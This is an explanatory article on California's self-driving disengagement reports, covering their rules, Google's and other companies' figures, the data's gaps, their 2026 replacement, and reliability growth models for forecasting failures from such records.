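# California's self-driving disengagement reports as a precedent for AI incident reporting, and whether such data can support reliability forecasts

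## What were California's disengagement reports, and how did they work?

Disengagement reports were annual filings by companies testing self-driving cars on California's public roads. They listed each time a car's automated driving switched off because the technology had failed or because safety required a person to take over, and they gave the number of miles the cars had driven themselves. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) introduced the requirement in 2014, published the reports every year, and replaced them with a different set of reports in April 2026.

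Companies usually keep data on the reliability of their AI systems private, so *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data from Autonomous Vehicles* (Hong, Min and colleagues, 2021) used California's disengagement reports, which were public. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, now also requires frontier developers, the companies that train AI models above a set computing threshold, to report certain incidents. An incident is an event that a reporting rule requires a company to report, so the definition differs from rule to rule. The disengagement reporting rule was in force for more than eleven years, and statisticians have tried to make forecasts from its data, which makes it the closest precedent for forecasting from AI incident reports.

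### The law behind the reports

Before 2012, California neither banned self-driving cars nor had rules specific to them, and companies were already testing them on its roads. The California Legislature's *SB 1298* (2012) added section 38750 to the state's Vehicle Code. It allowed testing on public roads if the manufacturer showed proof of $5 million in insurance or an equivalent and put someone it employed or designated in the driver's seat. That person had to watch the car's operation and be able to take manual control immediately. A company that fitted autonomous technology to another company's car counted as the manufacturer of that technology, so the law also covered software companies like Google.

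The DMV created the duty to file disengagement reports through regulation. The statute itself doesn't require the reports, but it told the DMV to write regulations by 1 January 2015, including any testing standards the department thought necessary for safety. The testing rules took effect on 16 September 2014, according to the history note in the California Code of Regulations' *Definitions*. The reporting requirement was originally in section 227.46 of title 13 of that code. When the DMV rewrote the rules in 2018 to allow cars with nobody inside, it moved the requirement to section 227.50, the number cited in most later writing.

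Reporting was a condition of the permit to test. A company that broke the testing rules could lose its permit, and until 2026 the DMV had no milder penalty to impose, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). The DMV had also considered having independent testers put each vehicle through a demonstration drive, according to its *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2017), published with the draft of the 2018 rules. It dropped the plan because it could not formulate a pass mark that every tester would apply in the same way, and it continued to rely on what companies certified and reported about themselves.

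### What counted as a disengagement

Autoblog's *No sleeping in your autonomous car, warns California* (2014) reprinted the DMV's full order, including the original definition of a disengagement. The definition had two parts, both starting from a "deactivation of the autonomous mode". In autonomous mode, hardware and software do all the real-time work of driving, which includes steering, braking, watching the road and responding to what is there, but not choosing the destination.

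Under the first part of the definition, a deactivation counted as a disengagement when a failure of the autonomous technology was "detected". For example, if the software detected a sensor reading that made no sense and handed control to the driver, that counted whether or not anything dangerous was about to happen.

The other part covered takeovers by the test driver, where safe operation required the driver to switch the system off and take immediate manual control, even if the software may not have detected a problem. Braking because the car seems not to have detected a cyclist counts as this kind of disengagement, but switching the system off at the end of a shift does not, at least on the wording of the rule, because no technology failed and safety didn't require it. Companies had to decide for themselves which takeovers safety had "required", and that discretion became one of the main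 complaints about the data.

By 2017, 23 manufacturers were testing in California with drivers at the wheel, and some had built vehicles that could run without a driver. The DMV therefore added a clause for driverless cars to its definition of disengagement. Under the amended rules, set out in the California DMV's *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), a driverless car has disengaged when the safety of the vehicle, its occupants or the public requires someone to deactivate the technology. That person might be a passenger or a remote operator, who monitors the car from outside over a communication link.

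The rules covered vehicles at Levels 3 to 5 on the automation scale of SAE International, an engineering standards body. At those levels the system can do the whole driving task, at least in some conditions. The rules did not cover driver-assistance features in ordinary cars, such as Level 2 systems, which can steer and brake but need a human to supervise throughout.

### From permit to publication

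A company had to start keeping data on disengagements the day it received its testing permit. The reporting year ran from 1 December to 30 November, and the report was due by 1 January. A company's first report covered a longer period, from the date of its permit to 30 November of the following year, so a permit issued in early January would lead to a first report on almost 23 months of driving. This longer period explains why the first batch of reports was small. Eleven companies held permits in January 2016, but only seven had to file by the first of that month, according to Automotive Fleet's *Google's Self-Driving Software Still Learning* (2016): Volkswagen/Audi, Mercedes-Benz, Google, Delphi, Tesla, Bosch and Nissan.

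In its later form, section 227.50 required the following for the disengagements in the report:

- whether the vehicle was capable of running without a driver, and whether it had one at the time
- the kind of place: interstate, freeway, highway, rural road, street or parking facility
- the facts that caused the disengagement, such as weather, road surface, traffic, construction or a collision, in language that a non-technical reader could follow
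- who or what initiated it: the technology itself, the test driver, a remote operator or a passenger

Along with this list, the company had to report the miles each vehicle drove in autonomous mode on public roads each month. The filings also identified the vehicles and, in later years, gave the date of each event.

Hong and colleagues note that the public record gives only the number of disengagements per month up to 30 November 2017, and exact dates from 1 December 2017. Without dates, a statistician can't tell whether a monthly total of six means six events spread over four weeks or six in one afternoon. Mileage was still reported only by month, so Hong and colleagues had to assume that each car drove the same distance every day of a given month.

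The same revision removed other details. The 2014 rule had required reports to state whether a disengagement was part of a planned test and how much time passed between the car's alert and the driver taking manual control. The DMV's 2017 draft kept both requirements and added a third, the type of incident that the transfer of control had prevented. After public comment, the department removed all three, according to its *Final Statement of Reasons* for the 2018 rules. The incident type was probably the most serious omission, because readers could have used it to distinguish takeovers that prevented a crash from those that were merely cautious.

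Companies filed on a standard form, OL 311R. By September 2024, the California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode* also allowed them to submit it through the DMV's web portal. The DMV published the reports on its website, usually with a press release early in the year. In February 2019 it announced 48 reports covering about 2.05 million miles, up from roughly 500,000 the year before (California DMV, 2019). The early files were not easy to use. Those for the year to November 2018 were PDFs, which Hong and colleagues converted by hand.

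The last reports of this kind came out on 20 February 2026 and covered more than 9 million miles. The reporting year began on 1 December 2024, so a disengagement on its first day became public almost fifteen months later. In its release, *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test Miles* (2026), the California DMV warned that the reports were not designed for comparing companies. It also said that they excluded driving on private roads or in other states, simulation, and any system below Level 3.

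The biggest exclusion was commercial service. Section 227.50 applied to holders of testing permits, and companies filed no disengagement reports for driving done under a deployment permit, which lets a company carry the public for a fee or sell its vehicles. This exclusion mattered little in 2016, when nobody had a deployment permit, but it mattered a good deal by 2025. Waymo, the robotaxi company that grew out of Google's project, drove 32.3 million miles with passengers between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025, by the California State Assembly's count.

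### Collision reports, state and federal

Companies reported crashes under a separate rule, section 227.48. If a test vehicle was involved in a collision that caused injury, death or any property damage, even a scraped bumper, the company had to report it to the DMV within ten days on form OL 316. The report had to include the names and addresses of the people involved and a full account of what happened. A 2017 revision of the form added space for the location of the damage, the weather, the lighting, the road conditions and the vehicles' movements before the collision.

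A single incident could count as both a disengagement and a reportable collision. In October 2021, a Pony.ai test car hit a road divider and a traffic sign. Federal investigators found that a diagnostic function had wrongly flagged a harmless rounding discrepancy as an error in the car's location and shut down the automated driving. The car crashed within 2.5 seconds of the shutdown. The shutdown fits the definition of a disengagement because the system had detected an apparent failure, and the impact fits the definition of a reportable collision.

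Researchers have mostly preferred disengagement data to collision data. One reason, given by Hong and colleagues, is that responsibility for a collision is often hard to settle. A self-driving car hit from behind while waiting at a light, for example, has been in a collision but has not failed. Another reason is that Section 227.48 did not require mileage, so anyone who wanted a crash rate for the test fleets had to take the miles from the disengagement reports.

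In June 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator, issued a Standing General Order requiring manufacturers and operators to report crashes. According to CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Orders Crash Reporting for ADAS and Automated Driving System Equipped Vehicles* (2021), the order covered Level 2 driver assistance as well as Levels 3 to 5. In that respect it was much broader than California's rules, and it applied to commercial service as well as testing. It also required faster reporting. FleetOwner reported that the original order gave companies 24 hours to notify the agency of a crash that caused serious injury or death.

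NHTSA issued the third amended version of the order on 24 April 2025, and it took effect on 16 June 2025. The agency said the changes would reduce the reporting burden and focus on safety-critical information. In May 2026 it sought approval to keep collecting the reports for another three years, in a notice titled *Incident Reporting for Automated Driving Systems (ADS) and Level 2 Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*. According to PolicyRisk's summary of that notice, *NHTSA Wants More Data on Robotaxi Crashes*, a crash qualifies if the system was engaged at any point in the 30 seconds before impact and the consequences were serious enough, such as a death, a trip to hospital or an inflated air bag. The 30-second window means that a crash can still count when the system disengages just before impact, as Pony.ai's did.

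California's regulations of 28 April 2026 require holders of every type of permit to report crashes in the federal format, and the requirement will remain even if the federal government withdraws its own order. According to the Assembly's paper for a hearing that June, self-driving companies had reported 927 crashes to NHTSA in the previous twelve months. Since 2021 the federal reports had included 218 crashes with injuries, most of them minor, and two deaths.

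### Reading Google's first report

Google's first filing covers 24 September 2014 to 30 November 2015, a little over 14 months. The company reported 272 occasions when the software detected a failure and alerted the driver to take over immediately, and 69 when the test driver decided to take over for safety. Automotive Fleet's summary, published when the report came out, contains nearly everything needed to calculate a failure rate.

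The car's system detected the 272 failures by running thousands of checks on itself every second. Typical causes were a broken link between the main driving computer and its backup, odd readings from the sensors that track the car's position and acceleration, and anomalies in the monitoring of steering or brakes. The car then alerted the driver with a sound and a visual signal, and the driver took control after 0.84 seconds on average. For the 69 takeovers that drivers began themselves, the car saved a record of the moments before each takeover. Engineers studied each event and could simulate thousands of variations of it.

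On their own, these numbers say little about reliability. A fleet that hardly left the garage would have had fewer disengagements, and a larger fleet more, with exactly the same software. The missing quantity is exposure, the amount of use during which failures could have occurred. For cars the usual measure is miles driven in autonomous mode, and Google reported 424,331 of them on public roads. Treating every disengagement as a failure, and dividing the failures by the exposure, gives the failure rate:

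failure rate = failures ÷ exposure = (272 + 69) ÷ 424,331 miles ≈ 0.80 per 1,000 miles

That is one disengagement for every 1,244 miles or so. The same division works for each kind of event separately.

| Event in Google's report | Number | Per 1,000 miles | Miles per event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure detected by the software | 272 | 0.64 | 1,560 |
| Takeover begun by the test driver | 69 | 0.16 | 6,150 |
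| All disengagements | 341 | 0.80 | 1,244 |
| Driver takeover that probably averted a crash (included in the 69) | 13 | 0.03 | 32,600 |

It is easy to calculate the disengagement rate with the wrong mileage. Google also mentioned that its cars had by then driven more than 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode, but that is the whole project's running total, and most of those miles lie outside the period and place in which Google counted the 341 disengagements. Dividing 341 by that total would give about 0.26 per 1,000 miles, less than a third of the correct rate. The following year's report supports using 424,331 miles instead. In it, Waymo, as the project was by then called, gave 635,868 miles on California's public roads for the year to November 2016 and called this a 50 percent increase on the previous period. A 50 percent increase on 424,331 is 636,497, which is close to the mileage Waymo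 reported.

A mile is also a rough unit. Most of Google's safety-related disengagements happened on city streets, where more can go wrong than on a freeway. If the company had moved half its testing to freeways, its failure rate would probably have fallen without any change to the software.

The average of 0.80 also obscures a steep improvement. Google's cars drove 785 miles for each detected failure in the last quarter of 2014 and 5,318 in the last quarter of 2015, nearly seven times as far. Over the full 424,331 miles, the earlier rate would have produced about 540 detected failures and the later one about 80. The actual count was 272, so the average rate doesn't describe the cars at either the start or the end of the period. Using the 14-month average to forecast the following year would have predicted far too many failures, unless the improvement had reversed.

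Google's engineers also judged that 13 of the 69 driver takeovers had probably prevented a crash. All 13 happened in roughly the first 194,000 miles, a rate of about one every 15,000 miles. At that rate, there would have been around fifteen more between April and November 2015, when the cars drove more than 230,000 miles, but there were none. Google volunteered this analysis. The 2014 rule did not require companies to report which takeovers had prevented a crash, and the DMV dropped a proposed question about this from its 2018 revision, so later filers did not have to report it either.

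## What did the counts miss, and why did California drop them in 2026?

Failure rates such as Google's 0.80 per 1,000 miles are hard to compare across companies. For the year to November 2016, Waymo reported 124 disengagements in 635,868 miles, and Delphi, a maker of car parts, reported 178 in 3,125. Per mile, Delphi's cars disengaged about 290 times as often. Better technology probably explains some of the gap, but the two companies may also have counted different things, driven on different roads and employed drivers with different habits. The filings did not include enough information to separate these causes.

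### The ranking for 2016

*Autonomous Vehicles Not Ready for Deployment Without Drivers to Grab the Wheel*, an analysis by the consumer advocacy group Consumer Watchdog, lists disengagements and miles for nine companies. They rank as follows by disengagements per mile.

| Company | Autonomous miles | Disengagements | Per 1,000 miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 635,868 | 124 | 0.2 |
| BMW | 638 | 1 | 1.6 |
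| Ford | 590 | 3 | 5.1 |
| Nissan | 4,099 | 28 | 6.8 |
| GM Cruise | 10,015 | 284 | 28 |
| Delphi | 3,125 | 178 | 57 |
| Tesla | 550 | 182 | 331 |
| Mercedes-Benz | 673 | 336 | 499 |
| Bosch | 981 | 1,442 | 1,470 |

Bosch's rate is about 7,500 times Waymo's, a gap that is hard to explain by engineering alone. BMW ranks second on the basis of a single disengagement in 638 miles. If disengagements happen independently and at a steady rate, the 95 percent confidence interval for BMW's true rate runs from one per 25,000 miles to one per 115 miles. That rate could have been several times lower than Waymo's or higher than Nissan's.

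Chance matters much less for Waymo and Delphi, because both reported more than a hundred events. On the same assumptions, the ratio between their disengagement rates is between 230 and 370. Real disengagements tend to cluster, for instance when one fault recurs all afternoon, so the true range is wider. But even if the variance were ten times what the assumptions imply, the ratio would still be at least about 140.

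The ratio shows that reportable takeovers and shutdowns were far more frequent per mile in Delphi's test programme, but not that Waymo's software was 290 times as reliable. If Delphi's roads were three times as demanding, its drivers took over three times as readily, and it counted three times as large a share of the takeovers, those factors would multiply to 27, leaving about an elevenfold difference between the two systems. If each factor were five, the remaining difference would be little more than twofold. These factors are invented, and the filings contain no data for estimating the real ones.

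The ranking was also a poor guide to which companies would make the most progress. Cruise's disengagement rate in 2016 was about four times Nissan's, but by August 2023 Cruise had state approval to run a commercial service around the clock, according to the California State Assembly's hearing paper. The 2016 figures may still have been right, since Cruise had seven years to improve its technology.

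### What the filings left out

Companies decided for themselves which of their drivers' takeovers had been necessary for safety. Bosch reported 1,442 disengagements in 981 miles, or about one every 0.7 miles, which is more likely a record of nearly every takeover than a count of separate dangers. BMW reported only one disengagement, which could reflect a strict reading of the rule, an easy route or good software. Companies didn't have to list the takeovers they left out, so outsiders couldn't recount all the takeovers by a common standard.

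Test drivers also differ in how long they wait before taking over. Of the 69 driver takeovers in Google's first report, 56 had probably not prevented a crash. Bolder drivers might not have taken over in many of those 56 situations. If they had taken over in none of them, the rate of driver takeovers would have fallen from 0.16 to 0.03 per 1,000 miles, with the same software and the same number of averted crashes. More cautious drivers would have raised the rate and made the car look worse.

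Disengagement rates are hard to adjust for route because companies reported each car's mileage as a monthly total, without dividing it by type of road. In 2016, 112 of Waymo's 124 disengagements happened on local streets, but whether the rate was higher there depends on how much of its mileage was on those streets. If the share was 80 percent, Waymo's rate was 0.22 per 1,000 miles on local streets and 0.09 elsewhere. If it was 95 percent, the rate was 0.19 on local streets and 0.38 elsewhere. Delphi's stated reasons for disengaging included construction zones, lane changes in heavy traffic, emergency vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists. These suggest busy roads, but they don't show how many miles Delphi drove on them.

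The counts excluded driving in other states. Crash reports give a rough idea of how much that left out. By the Assembly's count, companies had reported 1,352 crashes in California to the federal regulator since 2021, 435 in Arizona and 237 in Texas, so about a third of the reported crashes in those three states happened outside California. The counts also excluded self-driving trucks, because California banned automated vehicles of 10,001 pounds or more until April 2026. In a veto message printed in the California State Assembly's *Assembly Journal* (2024), Governor Gavin Newsom counted 35 jurisdictions that had already authorised tests of such vehicles. Cannon (2026) wrote in *California sets rules for driverless trucking* that California had lost considerable ground to Texas and Arizona as a result. A company with test sites in several states could also test its least reliable software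 elsewhere and bring it to California once it had improved.

Some companies had permits but few or no miles to report. Tesla's 550 miles for 2016 came from four cars in October and November. Although Tesla already held a permit, it reported no miles for the other ten months of the reporting year. The failure rate for those months is undefined, because it is zero divided by zero, but a careless table could show it as a perfect score. Readers also couldn't tell whether the company had stopped work or moved its testing to simulation or another state.

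California did not require disengagement reports to include the software version. Pony.ai corrected the faulty code behind its October 2021 crash immediately afterwards, and federal investigators accepted the correction as a sufficient remedy for the three cars affected. Miles driven before and after such a fix are evidence about two different systems, but an annual count adds them together. When the California DMV proposed new rules in April 2025, it added the software version to its permit application forms. Its stated reason was to track safety risks by version.

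Cars left the data once they moved into commercial service, so more driving went unreported as the technology improved. Waymo drove 61.5 million miles between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025, by the Assembly's count, while all companies together logged about 9 million test miles in the last reporting year. Because the most mature systems were the most likely to leave, the disengagement data increasingly covered less mature ones. The average across companies still reporting could therefore worsen even if every company improved.

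On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco put out traffic signals, and Waymo's cars stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more. Emergency dispatchers called the company 31 times and were on hold for 53 minutes during one call. The DMV did not require disengagement reports for any of this from cars in commercial service. *AB 3061* (2024), a bill analysis by the Assembly Committee on Communications and Conveyance, had already reported that the department was learning about stranded cars from social media and the news. The California Public Utilities Commission did collect quarterly data from passenger services, including miles, trip times and complaints, but the analysis found no indication that the DMV reviewed those reports.

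### The incentive to discourage takeovers

Several of these gaps let companies improve the figure without improving the car. A company that expected investors and journalists to judge it on takeovers could choose quieter streets, test new software in Nevada, or read the word "requires" more strictly, all without filing a false report.

Pressure on the test drivers would be more dangerous. While the software is unfinished, the driver's readiness to take over is the main protection for everyone else on the road, and a driver who knows that each takeover counts against the employer has a reason to wait another second. Google's engineers identified 13 crashes that would probably have happened if drivers had not taken over. Such takeovers count the same as software failures, even though the driver succeeded.

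The filings can't show whether any company discouraged takeovers, because a takeover that never happens leaves no record unless the car then crashes. Collision reports were a partial check, though companies wrote those too. In October 2023 a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian 20 feet after a human driver had knocked her into its path. The DMV withdrew Cruise's permit after claims that the company had paused its video of the crash before the dragging began. Police and witnesses can also describe a collision, but most disengagements had no witness outside the company.

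### What the reports were good for

Consumer Watchdog had harshly criticised the companies but praised the DMV for collecting and publishing their reports. John Simpson, the group's privacy project director, said the reports were "the only way the public can find out what's happening" when companies used public roads as laboratories. He wanted more disclosure, including video and technical data from any test car involved in an accident.

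Consumer Watchdog used the figures to argue that self-driving cars were not ready to operate without human drivers. That argument did not depend on a fair ranking, because even Waymo's cars, which had by far the lowest rate of the nine, disengaged once every 5,128 miles. This is reasonable evidence that the cars of 2016 needed a human driver. It is weaker evidence of how often they would have crashed without one, because many takeovers were precautionary and a driverless car can sometimes deal with a fault by stopping. Consumer Watchdog described all 124 of Waymo's disengagements as failures of its technology, without separating out the precautionary ones.

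The public also learned what kinds of situation caused the cars problems. Waymo reported trouble with construction zones, other road users and perception, as well as software glitches and unwanted manoeuvres. Delphi reported poor lane markings and a failure to detect a traffic light. Those descriptions remain useful even where the totals aren't comparable.

Disengagement rates were more reliable for tracking one company over time than for ranking companies, and most of the data's value lay in tracking. Waymo's rate fell from 0.8 per 1,000 miles in its first report to 0.2 in its second. If its drivers, routes and counting practices stayed roughly the same, most of that fall was real improvement, and no other public source would have shown it. Researchers such as Hong and colleagues could attempt forecasts only because California had published both failures and miles driven for many companies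 over several years.

### AB 3061, the attempt to extend reporting

In February 2024 Assembly Member Matt Haney introduced *Assembly Bill No. 3061* (California Legislature, 2024), which would have required companies to report incidents involving their cars in commercial service as well as their cars in testing.

The version that the Assembly Committee on Communications and Conveyance considered in April 2024 would have required companies, from 31 July 2025, to report every collision, traffic violation and disengagement, along with any discrimination or barrier to access that a disabled passenger faced. The DMV would have had to publish each report within 30 days, removing only personal information. It could have fined a company up to $26,315 a day, and up to about $131.6 million for a related series of violations. The bill would also have added an outside check that disengagement reports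 had never had, by letting members of the public with direct evidence of an incident file their own reports and requiring the company to investigate any that the DMV found credible.

Supporters included Consumer Watchdog, the Teamsters union, California's professional firefighters and San Francisco's county transportation authority. Consumer Watchdog objected that the DMV did not collect or publish data once a company moved to full deployment. The Autonomous Vehicle Industry Association was the only registered opponent. The committee expected opponents to call the requirements "unworkable and duplicative", because companies already reported crashes to the federal government and some service data to the Public Utilities Commission.

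The bill would still have let companies decide which takeovers were necessary for safety, because it reused the DMV's definition of a disengagement almost word for word.

The Senate passed an amended version by 31 votes to 7 on 27 August 2024, and the Assembly accepted the changes by 65 to 4 the next day, according to LegiScan's *Votes* (2024). The amended bill gave the DMV 90 days to publish reports and called for quarterly summaries of miles, immobilizations and traffic citations. Newsom vetoed it on 27 September. In his message, printed in the California State Assembly's journal, he supported the bill's intent but called its timeline infeasible for the DMV. He also said that draft regulations, then open for comment, would address many of the same concerns. The regulations that followed brought commercial cars into the DMV's data but left out disengagements.

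### The rules of 28 April 2026

California now requires five kinds of periodic or incident report instead of the previous two. A company's permit determines which ones it files and how often, according to the California DMV's memo to the industry, *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026).

| Report | What a company must report | During testing | In commercial service |
|---|---|---|---|
| System failure | A person at the wheel takes over in response to a malfunction that stops the system driving reliably | Monthly, for cars with a test driver | Quarterly, for Level 3 cars |
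| Vehicle immobilization | A driverless car stops in a traffic lane and cannot continue until someone retrieves or drives it | Monthly, for driverless cars | Quarterly, for Level 4 and 5 cars |
| Hard braking | The car sheds at least 3 metres per second of speed, braking harder than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second, where the limit is 35 mph or more | Monthly | Not required |
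| Miles travelled | Autonomous driving on public roads | Monthly | Quarterly |
| Collision | A crash that meets the federal reporting criteria | Within five days, then updates and monthly reports | Same |

The system failure report (officially the "dynamic driving task performance relevant system failure" report) directly replaces the disengagement report. The equivalent for driverless cars, which have nobody at the wheel to take over, is the immobilization report. It must include the length of the stop in minutes and whether the car blocked an emergency vehicle, stopped on rail tracks or was one of several stranded together.

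Hard-braking reports cover a different weakness of automated cars. Rear-end collisions made up 58 percent of the crashes that companies reported to the DMV between 2018 and 2022, according to research cited in the California State Assembly's paper, and federal regulators investigated Cruise over inappropriate hard braking. A measured threshold defines hard braking, so neither a driver nor a company's lawyer can decide whether an event counts. After industry comments, the DMV limited the reports to roads with speed limits of 35 mph or more, on the grounds that unexpected braking is more dangerous there, and it no longer asks companies to explain what caused each event.

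Collision reporting under the new rules began immediately, on 28 April 2026. The DMV gave companies 120 days to prepare for the other reports, so monthly reporting began on 26 August, and the first quarterly reports were due by 30 September. The last published disengagements date from November 2025. On that timetable, neither series covers takeovers from December 2025 until the following summer. Anyone joining the two records has to account for this gap of more than half a year and for a change of definition.

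Monthly filing is a large improvement on a system in which some events took fifteen months to reach the public. California DMV's *Dynamic Driving Task Performance Relevant System Failure Reporting Template* (2025) records the date, time and coordinates of each failure. The coordinates have four decimal places, which locates the failure to within about eleven metres, so a reader could work out the type of road. The form also sorts causes into nine categories, from software and hardware issues to weather and the actions of other road users.

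However, the form has no field for the software version, although the DMV had added one to its permit applications. Unlike the old filings, it also doesn't identify the vehicle. Companies that supply privately owned cars for non-commercial use may leave out the date, time and place of each failure, so the public record for those cars could contain quarterly totals at best.

Truck companies need 500,000 miles at each stage of testing, and they may now drive up to 400,000 of them outside California, according to the California DMV's *Order to Adopt*. The conditions must be comparable, and the companies must supply the same kinds of failure, crash and braking data. They submit these data with a permit application rather than in the monthly series.

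It is less clear what the public will see. AB 3061 would have set a deadline for publication. The memo to industry explains how companies must file but does not mention publication. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), the press release announcing the rules, promises greater transparency but does not specify which reports will be published. The DMV apparently expected the public to see some of them, since one of its reasons for raising the braking threshold was that reports of harmless manoeuvres could mislead the public about safety.

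### Did the old rule really cover any deactivation?

The DMV's April 2025 proposal kept disengagement reports and would have made them part of applications to expand driverless testing. According to California DMV's *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text*, the department dropped the reports in response to comments from industry, although consumer advocates and local transport agencies also took part in the June 2025 public hearing. Companies argued that disengagements, immobilizations and system failures all capture moments when the automated system stops driving. They said disengagements had the least direct link to safety of the three, because test drivers often switch the system off for discretionary or routine reasons.

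The California DMV accepted the argument. In its final explanation, it wrote that disengagement reporting "did not provide meaningful safety insights" and that the replacement would capture performance problems rather than operational decisions or conservative safety practices. The companies had an interest in ending a measure that made some of them look bad, but their complaint was fair. Google's own analysis suggests that most driver takeovers in its first report had not prevented a crash.

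The department's description of the old rule is harder to accept. It said companies had to report "any deactivation of autonomous mode, including precautionary or routine interventions", but the definition in the California Code of Regulations covered only failures and takeovers needed for safety. A precautionary takeover might qualify, because the driver can't wait to find out whether the car would have driven safely, but a routine one would not.

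Waymo cannot have reported every deactivation in its 2016 filing. A test car returns to human control at least once a shift, so a company that reported every deactivation would report one every few hours of driving. Waymo reported one every 5,128 miles, which is more than 200 hours at an average of 25 mph. Bosch reported one every 0.7 miles and may have come close to reporting them all. Delphi reported one every 18 miles, which could reflect either full or partial reporting.

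Most likely, some companies filed much more than the text required, and the DMV described what it had been receiving. A cautious company had reason to over-report, since it could lose its permit for leaving out a reportable event but would only rank worse for including an unnecessary one. A company that cared more about its ranking had reason to under-report. The dataset therefore mixes over-reporting and under-reporting in unknown proportions, and no statistical adjustment can correct that without access to the companies' own logs. The DMV could have tightened the definition and audited those logs, but it instead changed which event companies had to report.

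The new definition of a system failure still depends on judgment. The California DMV's January 2026 draft, *Express Terms*, describes it as a malfunction that keeps the automated system from doing its share of the driving reliably and "on a sustained basis". A broken sensor clearly qualifies, but a car that works as designed and misjudges a cyclist may not. The draft includes situations in which the system's performance is "degraded or inhibited". A company could read that broadly enough to include the misjudgment, or it could argue that one mistake is not a malfunction and that nothing prevented the car from driving reliably afterwards. If the driver switched the system off before braking, the event might not count as hard braking either, because that rule applies only in autonomous mode.

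Applied to Google's first report, the new definition would cover most or all of the 272 failures that the software detected. People could disagree about whether it would cover the 69 takeovers that drivers initiated, which include all 13 that probably prevented a crash. The classification also matters more to companies now, because an application for commercial deployment must include the previous twelve months of system failures or immobilizations.

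## How do reliability growth methods turn failure records into forecasts?

Google's cars improved so quickly in 2015 that anyone making a forecast for 2016 had to estimate how much more the software would improve as well as how far the cars would drive. Engineers had faced this problem for decades with aircraft parts, weapons and computer programs. For example, *Reliability Modeling for Safety-Critical Software* (Schneidewind, 1997) applied reliability predictions to the Space Shuttle's flight software. The usual tool is a reliability growth model, a statistical curve that an analyst fits to past failures and extends to predict future ones.

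*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) describes the cycle behind reliability growth models. A system fails, engineers change the software to remove the cause, and use resumes until the next failure reveals another cause. If the repairs work, the gaps between failures tend to lengthen. After gaps of 500, 900, 1,400 and 2,600 miles, the next is more likely to be thousands of miles long than hundreds, though chance makes any single gap a poor guide to the trend.

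The biggest gains usually come early. Suppose a car has one defect that causes a failure every 1,000 miles on average and another that causes one every 50,000. In 5,000 miles of testing, the common defect is almost certain to cause a failure, while the rare one has about a 10 percent chance of doing so. Fixing the common defect cuts the failure rate by 98 percent.

### Faults and failures

*Software Reliability Growth Models Predict Autonomous Vehicle Disengagement Events* (Merkel, 2018) uses "fault" for an underlying defect in the software, like the defects in this example, and "failure" for an occasion when the software doesn't perform as specified. A fault can sit in a program for years without causing a failure. *Good enough reliability models* (2024), a post on the software engineering blog Shape of Code, lists three things that must happen before a user sees anything wrong: a developer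 makes a coding mistake, someone supplies input that triggers it, and the unintended behaviour spreads far enough through the system to have a visible effect.

In Pony.ai's 2021 crash, the fault was the error in the diagnostic code, and the failure was the shutdown that it caused.

The failures that companies record don't correspond one to one with the faults that engineers fix. A single fault can cause a dozen failures before anyone repairs it. A cautious driver's takeover may not result from any fault, and such takeovers can continue at the same rate while the software improves because engineers have nothing to fix.

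### The Poisson process

Most of the common models treat failures as a Poisson process, the standard mathematical description of events that occur independently of one another. If a stretch of driving has an expected number of failures m, the probability of exactly n failures is

P(n) = mⁿ e⁻ᵐ ÷ n!

With two failures expected, there is a 14 percent chance of none and a 5 percent chance of five or more.

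In the simplest Poisson process, the failure rate is constant, so a graph of cumulative failures against miles rises roughly in a straight line. A system that is repaired during testing requires a nonhomogeneous Poisson process, in which the rate changes as testing goes on. The National Research Council's *Reliability Growth* (2015), a review of how the US Department of Defense uses these models, defines this process as one in which the number of failures in any stretch of testing follows a Poisson distribution and the numbers in non-overlapping stretches are independent.

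Two functions describe such a process. The intensity, λ(t), is the expected number of failures per unit of exposure at the moment when the system has accumulated exposure t. The expected cumulative count, μ(t), is the total number of failures expected from the start up to t. It equals the area under the intensity curve. A forecast for the stretch from t₁ to t₂ is a subtraction:

expected failures from t₁ to t₂ = μ(t₂) − μ(t₁)

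Failures can be unevenly spaced even when the intensity falls smoothly. *NHPP power law*, a page in the statistics handbook of the US standards agency NIST, includes a simulated example of one such model, with an expected failure count of μ(t) = 0.2 t^0.4. The simulation produced 13 failures by time 15,053, when the formula gives an expected count of 9.4. No failures occurred between times 3,427 and 11,871, and then two came within 107 units of each other. Both the long gap and the close pair were due to chance, though an engineer watching that record might have seen them as a breakthrough followed by a relapse.

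### Four growth curves

Reliability growth models differ mainly in the shape of μ(t). In the table, a and b stand for different quantities in different rows.

| Model | Expected failures, μ(t) | Intensity, λ(t) | Total in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power law (Duane, Crow-AMSAA) | a t^b | a b t^(b−1) | No limit |
| Goel-Okumoto | a (1 − e^(−bt)) | a b e^(−bt) | a |
| Musa-Okumoto | (1/θ) ln(1 + λ₀θt) | λ₀ ÷ (1 + λ₀θt) | No limit |
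| Gompertz | a k^(b^t) | a k^(b^t) b^t ln(b) ln(k) | a |

The power law dates from 1964, when Duane plotted the cumulative failures of aircraft accessories against cumulative test time on logarithmic axes and found that the points fell close to a straight line. Larry Crow later modelled the pattern as a Poisson process, and the US Army Materiel Systems Analysis Activity (AMSAA) popularised the model. If the exponent b is below 1, reliability is growing; if it equals 1, the failure rate is constant; if it is above 1, reliability is declining. With b = 0.6, doubling the test time raises the total number of failures by only about half.

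The National Research Council points out that the power law's intensity falls continuously during a test, while a real system improves in steps as engineers install fixes. The formula's intensity also rises without limit as t approaches 0. ReliaSoft's *Crow-AMSAA (NHPP)*, the manual for a commercial reliability program, recommends the model for tracking progress within one phase of testing, not across phases. NIST advises holding the intensity at its last level once engineers stop making improvements.

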